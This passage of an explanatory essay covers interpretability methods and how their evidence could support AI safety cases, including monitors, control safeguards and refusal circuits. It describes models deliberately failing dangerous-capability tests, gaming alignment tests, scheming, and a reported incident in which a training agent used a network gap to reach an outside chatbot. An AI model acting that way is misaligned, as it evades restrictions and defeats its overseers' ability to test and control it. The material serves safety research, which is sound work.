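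Sparse attention works similarly. A quick scoring step selects some of the earlier tokens, and the attention heads use only those. DeepSeek's open model V3.2, from 2025, uses both sparse attention and mixture-of-experts layers. In most of its layers, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts and to one more that is always active. Each expert has 2,048 neurons. The model's attention selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens.

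| Model | Reason for sparsity | What one token can use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MLP | Efficiency | 18,432 of 526,336 neurons |
| Sparse Transformer, MLP | Interpretability | 8 of 8,192 neurons |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, attention | Efficiency | Up to 2,048 earlier tokens |
| Post-trained OLMo-7B, attention | Interpretability | About 1 token per head |

DeepSeek's router excludes 96.5% of the neurons in a layer, but the remaining 18,432 can mix unrelated features just as neurons in a dense MLP can. Its attention is dense on texts of 2,048 tokens or fewer. On a text of 100,000 tokens, it removes about 98% of the possible connections for the last token, but still leaves far too many for a person to follow. A researcher can see which tokens the model selected, but still has to work out why it selected them and which ones mattered.

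The experts would be more useful if each had a subject, such as law or chemistry. Mistral looked for this in its Mixtral model in 2024 and found no obvious division by topic. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax. For example, indentation in code often went to the same experts. Training usually pushes routers to spread tokens fairly evenly so that no chip sits idle. This works against specialisation by subject, because some subjects are much rarer than others.

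Mixture-of-experts layers can make retrofitting harder. With 8 of 256 experts active per token, each expert processes an average of one token in 32, so a tool fitted to a single expert needs 32 times as much text to get the same number of examples. A small change in the input can also switch a token to a different expert, causing a sudden jump in the output that a transcoder has to reproduce.

Chips run fastest when they can skip large blocks of computation, but people trying to understand a model need single neurons or connections that do one thing. Mixture-of-experts models with much smaller experts would narrow this gap, and a developer could add a training penalty that encourages each expert to specialise. That would be a built-in interpretability method and would have its own effect on the loss, but it would start from an architecture that developers already know how to train at scale.

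## Which safety cases each approach could support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It often needs stronger evidence than debugging does, because a wrong explanation that would waste some of an engineer's time in debugging could do far more damage if someone relied on it to release the model.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough both to train and to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to explore such documentation.

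### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants its programmers to use an AI coding agent. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is safe enough to use on the company's own code |
| Argument | If the agent inserted a harmful change, a monitor or a human reviewer would catch it before release |
| Evidence | In tests, the monitor and reviewers together caught 297 of 300 harmful changes |
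| Assumptions | Real harmful changes resemble the test ones, and the company uses the version it tested |

A real safety case divides its main claim into many smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. For example, if one person wrote all 300 test changes, those changes may not resemble what an AI agent would write.

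The claim must also define the system and where it will operate. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for and state the conditions under which the system should be safe. For the coding agent, the boundary would include the model, its tools, the monitor and the reviewers. Interpretability provides evidence about the model alone, so it can support only part of this case.

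No safety case describes a system in full detail. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend searching a case for simplifications and asking whether each is "true enough" for the decision. A transcoder is one such simplification. One that reproduces a layer with 1% error may be accurate enough to explain how the model usually adds numbers, but the missing 1% could include the layer's whole response to a rare kind of request.

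### Three kinds of argument

The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an "inability" argument. Google DeepMind has published one about scheming, which is when a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. External reviewers of that case report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they raised new concerns that affect its scope and its usefulness for decisions.

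Inability arguments rely on the model failing tests of dangerous abilities, but a model could fail on purpose. If its activations show that it recognised a test and represented a reason to do badly, its low score no longer supports the claim that it lacks those abilities. Finding no such sign is much weaker evidence, because the interpretability tool may have missed it.

Once a model is capable enough to cause the harm, a developer can argue instead that safeguards would stop it. A monitor that reads activations could be one of those safeguards, but it adds protection only if it catches harmful actions the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text misses 10% of harmful actions, and one that reads activations misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 2% get past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one does, 10% still get past both. The developer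 therefore has to test the two together.

A developer can also argue that a model capable of causing the harm would not do so, because its dispositions are trustworthy. Internal evidence has the most to add to this argument, because two models can behave identically on every test for different reasons. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. But arguing from trustworthy dispositions also requires the strongest claims about a model's internals. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

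### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

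OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into three stages, and a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next one. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the main safeguards:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
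| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide release to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI mostly makes the safeguards argument, because it says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. After that, it relies more on the model's dispositions. Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. These tests mostly examine what the model does and writes, so evidence from activations could provide an independent check.

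OpenAI has also invited outsiders to examine its models, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, by examining four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
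- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Internal evidence bears most directly on the claim about detection, because a model may not write its reasoning down. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models as part of the same programme. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training and improve safety. This work is valuable, but it is not the same as establishing a claim that an outside reviewer can check.

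In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases will prevent dangerous releases. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. When pressure to continue is strong, a weak case could be treated as approval. Whether interpretability can answer this objection depends on which claims it can support.

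### Four claims about a model's internals

From weakest to strongest, a developer might claim that:

1. **Incident:** a named feature was active in a known incident.
2. **Monitor:** a monitor detects a known kind of computation at a measured rate.
3. **Circuit:** a known circuit produces a given behaviour on a stated set of inputs.
4. **Absence:** no harmful mechanism exists anywhere in the model.

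日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in its environment's network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. An investigator making the incident claim might say that a feature for "getting around a restriction" was active at the time. To support this, the investigator would need the saved text, the exact version of the model, a tool fitted to that version, and evidence that the feature's label is right.

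The investigator would also need to know how often the feature is active when nothing is wrong. If it is active on 0.1% of ordinary tokens, it should be active about 20 times in any transcript of 20,000 tokens. Even a feature that is active only in the incident may not have caused it. To test that, the investigator would have to suppress the feature and rerun the task.

To support the monitor claim, the developer needs held-out labelled examples of the computation. If the monitor misses none of 300 examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. The miss rate may be very different for unfamiliar kinds of cases. The examples also have to test whether the monitor detects the computation or only a related topic. A monitor for deception might react to any text about lying, so the developer should test it on honest writing about liars.

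False alarms also matter. Suppose the computation occurs in 100 of 10 million answers. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 1,000 would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Someone then has to respond to the alerts in time. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

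To support the circuit claim, the developer has to show that the circuit is sufficient and necessary in the full model, holds up under adversarial ablation, and predicts behaviour on new inputs. Even then, the circuit can support the claim only for the stated set of inputs. When Gao and colleagues checked circuit nodes across all their pretraining text, for example, only some kept exactly one meaning.

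The absence claim requires a complete account of the model, and an average measure of fidelity can't show that an account is complete. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a rare phrase, on one token in a million. If a replacement model omits this behaviour and its loss on those tokens is higher by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Yan and colleagues' replacements for single matrices changed the loss by up to about 0.002, 400 times as much, so a developer could miss the behaviour completely and still report excellent fidelity.

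The absence claim also requires defining a harmful mechanism, and many harms don't come from a single mechanism. Fluent writing, knowledge of a person's habits and the ability to send email are each harmless alone, but a model could combine them to deceive that person.

### What the methods can support today

| Method | Incident | Monitor | Circuit | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Yes, if fitted to the version involved | Possible, but a simple probe may do better | Partly: one prompt at a time, with error terms and frozen attention | No |
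| Transcoder adapters | Yes, for changes that fine-tuning made to MLPs | Possible in principle | Partly: shown for hesitation in one 7-billion-parameter model | No |
| Post-trained sparse attention | Partly: shows which tokens the model drew on, but not features | Possible in principle | Partly: simple tasks, and only if developers deploy the sparse version | No |
| Narrow bridged models | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet: first bridge tests used a four-layer model | No |
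| Weight-sparse models | Yes, but only in small research models | Possible in principle, in the same models | Yes, for a few simple Python tasks | No |
| Concept-layer models | Yes, mostly for topics | For topics, not for computations | No: the concepts explain only the last step | No |

The methods that best support the circuit claim apply to small models or narrow behaviours. Transcoders are the most practical choice for a frontier model, but they support the incident claim much better than the circuit claim. Narrow bridged models are meant to fill this gap, but the published experiments don't yet test them on a behaviour such as deception or refusal.

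Internal evidence can also defeat a safety case more easily than it can support one. One confirmed case of subversion would refute the claim that models have not attempted it during internal use, whereas thousands of clean transcripts only make the claim more likely. A tool that misses half of all cases could still find one, so it can be useful to a developer even though the developer cannot treat a lack of detections as evidence of safety.

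### A refusal claim argued from an adapter

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to refuse requests for help getting into other people's online accounts. In the safety case, the developer claims that when such a request is in English and no longer than 200 words, the model refuses because it recognises that the user lacks permission.

The claim that a model refuses a hacking request because it recognises a lack of permission is about a circuit, not just behaviour. The reason for the refusal matters because a model that recognises a lack of permission should also refuse requests with new wording, while one that reacts to the word "hack" would not.

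Hu and colleagues used transcoder adapters to study hesitation, not refusal, but a developer could follow much the same steps:

1. Train adapters on the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned one.
2. Test the hybrid, which has the fine-tuned model's attention and the base model's MLPs. If it already refuses, changes to the MLPs can't be the whole explanation.
3. Trace the first word of several refusals back to the adapter features that contributed to it.
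4. Counteract those features in the fine-tuned model and see whether it stops refusing.
5. Write new requests in which permission and wording point in different directions.

Here are some invented results from the last two steps:

| Request | Refusals | Refusals with the features counteracted |
|---|---|---|
| No permission, suspicious wording | 99% | 6% |
| No permission, innocent wording | 93% | 9% |
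| Permission, suspicious wording | 4% | 2% |

These results would be good evidence because the features clearly matter to the real model, and its refusals depend mostly on permission rather than wording. But the adapter can't explain how the model determines who has permission.

That step may happen in the base model. Fine-tuning might have added only what amounts to a rule to refuse when the base model represents a lack of permission. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies that make this plausible. One found that fine-tuning can add simple wrappers around a model's existing abilities. Another found that safety fine-tuning makes small changes to MLP weights that separate the activations for safe and unsafe requests. Hu and colleagues also warn that an adapter feature's examples show which inputs trigger new computation, but not whether the underlying representation is new.

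If the base model does not recognise that some kind of request lacks permission, the refusal features will stay inactive. The model may then help, since nothing in the adapter shows that fine-tuning removed the ability. To support the full claim, the developer would have to study the base model too, for example with ordinary transcoders, whose errors are much larger.

The adapter's accuracy is another weak point. Hu and colleagues' best replacement differed from the target model on the most likely next token 9.2% of the time, averaged over all kinds of text. The rate could be much higher on borderline requests, where the choice between refusing and helping is close, so the developer should directly measure how often the two models make the same choice on those requests.

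Feature labels may be least reliable on borderline requests. Descriptions of Hu and colleagues' features were more than 80% accurate when the examples came from the text that activated the features most strongly, but 69% to 73% accurate when they came evenly from all activating text. Borderline requests probably activate the refusal features weakly, so a label such as "user lacks permission" could be right for obvious cases but wrong for the ones that matter most.

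### The same claim argued from a concept layer

Now suppose the developer has a model like Steerling, with labelled concepts for account security and for refusal. The exact sum shows how much each part contributes to the first word of the answer. To explain the choice, the developer has to compare the word that starts a refusal, such as "Sorry", with the word that starts a helpful answer, such as "Sure". With invented numbers:

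| Part | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: account security | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Known: refusal | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Logit | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

A difference of 2.5 makes "Sorry" about 12 times as likely as "Sure". The account-security concept contributes a lot to both words but hardly affects the choice between them. The refusal concept accounts for nearly all of the difference.

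This argument avoids two of the adapter's problems. The numbers come from the deployed model, so the developer doesn't have to show that a replacement matches it. They also include the effects of all its training, so the sum doesn't leave out a base model.

But attributing the refusal to an active refusal concept is nearly circular. The claim was that the model refuses because the user lacks permission. The sum doesn't show what activated the refusal concept, because that happened earlier, in the backbone of transformer layers. The table would look the same if the word "hack" had activated the concept.

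A more specific concept, such as "user lacks permission", would help only partly. The developer could check whether it is active on the right requests and whether suppressing it changes the answer. But if the refusal concept also depends on the word "hack" through another path in the backbone, the sum can't reveal that. The developer would have to repeat the tests with mismatched wording or fit transcoders to the backbone. Most of the evidence that the model refuses because the user lacks permission would then come from methods that work on any finished model.

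### New inputs and later training

The claim covers short English requests. Users will also write in other languages, hold long conversations and give the model documents that contain instructions. Someone who wants to get around a refusal will look for inputs that the developer did not test.

The developer could check in live use whether the refusal features or concept become active. If they don't, the user may have permission, or the model may have failed to notice that the user lacks it. With a concept-layer model, the developer can also measure how much of each answer comes from the model's unknown concepts and residual. A high share would mean that the labels explain little of that answer, but a low share wouldn't show that the answer was right.

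Suppose people locked out of their own accounts complain, and the developer later trains the model to refuse less often. This update can change the circuit even if the refusal rate on the original test stays at 99%.

The developer can fit a new adapter between the same base model and the updated model, but its features may not correspond to those of the old adapter. Someone has to label the new features and repeat the tests.

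With a concept layer, the concept names stay the same from one model version to the next, which makes a change easier to overlook. Suppose the refusal concept's contribution to the choice falls from 3.0 to 1.2, while the contribution of the unknown concepts, which have no labels, rises from −0.7 to 1.1. The total across all concepts is still 2.5 and the model still refuses, but nearly half of that total now comes from the unknown concepts. The developer would notice only by tracking these contributions across versions.

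Safety engineers keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of service, as Long describes. Under the same practice, a change to a language model's weights should suspend any claim about a circuit until someone repeats the tests. Developers who release a new version every month or two would find this demanding.

### From a small model to a frontier model

Weight-sparse models have the best-understood circuits, but developers are unlikely to deploy one as a frontier assistant. To use a circuit from one of these models in a frontier model's safety case, a developer would have to show that the frontier model takes the same steps on the inputs the claim covers, and that no other part of it produces the same behaviour in a different way.

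Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit shows how difficult it is to use a small model's circuit as evidence about a frontier model. Dense models also fail on long lists, but they may use a different method. A stricter test would pad a short nested list with unrelated text. A model that averages brackets should fail because the padding lowers the average, while one that fails only when the list itself is long should still succeed. If a frontier model handles both long lists and padded short ones, it probably uses a different method or an additional one, and the small model's circuit is poor evidence about it.

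Similar failures are still only evidence about behaviour. The developer would also need to find the matching intermediate value in the frontier model, change it, and get the predicted effect. A bridge could help, but the argument would then depend on three claims: the circuit is faithful to the sparse model, the sparse model matches the dense one on the stated inputs, and the dense model uses the same steps. If a reviewer is 90% confident of each claim and treats them as independent, their confidence in the whole argument is only about 73%.

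For some behaviours, there may be nothing to transfer. A model trained only on short Python programs can't plan to deceive a supervisor, so it has no circuit for such planning that researchers could find. Larger sparse models might have one, but researchers have struggled to keep circuits small as models grow.

A developer would treat Steerling, a concept-layer model, as a prototype for a frontier model with the same design. Results from the prototype can help the developer decide whether to train the larger model. They can't show that the larger model's concepts will match their labels, because curves from Guide Labs' small models poorly predicted the overlap between Steerling's known and unknown concepts. Once the larger model exists, the developer can measure its concepts directly and use those measurements in the safety case.
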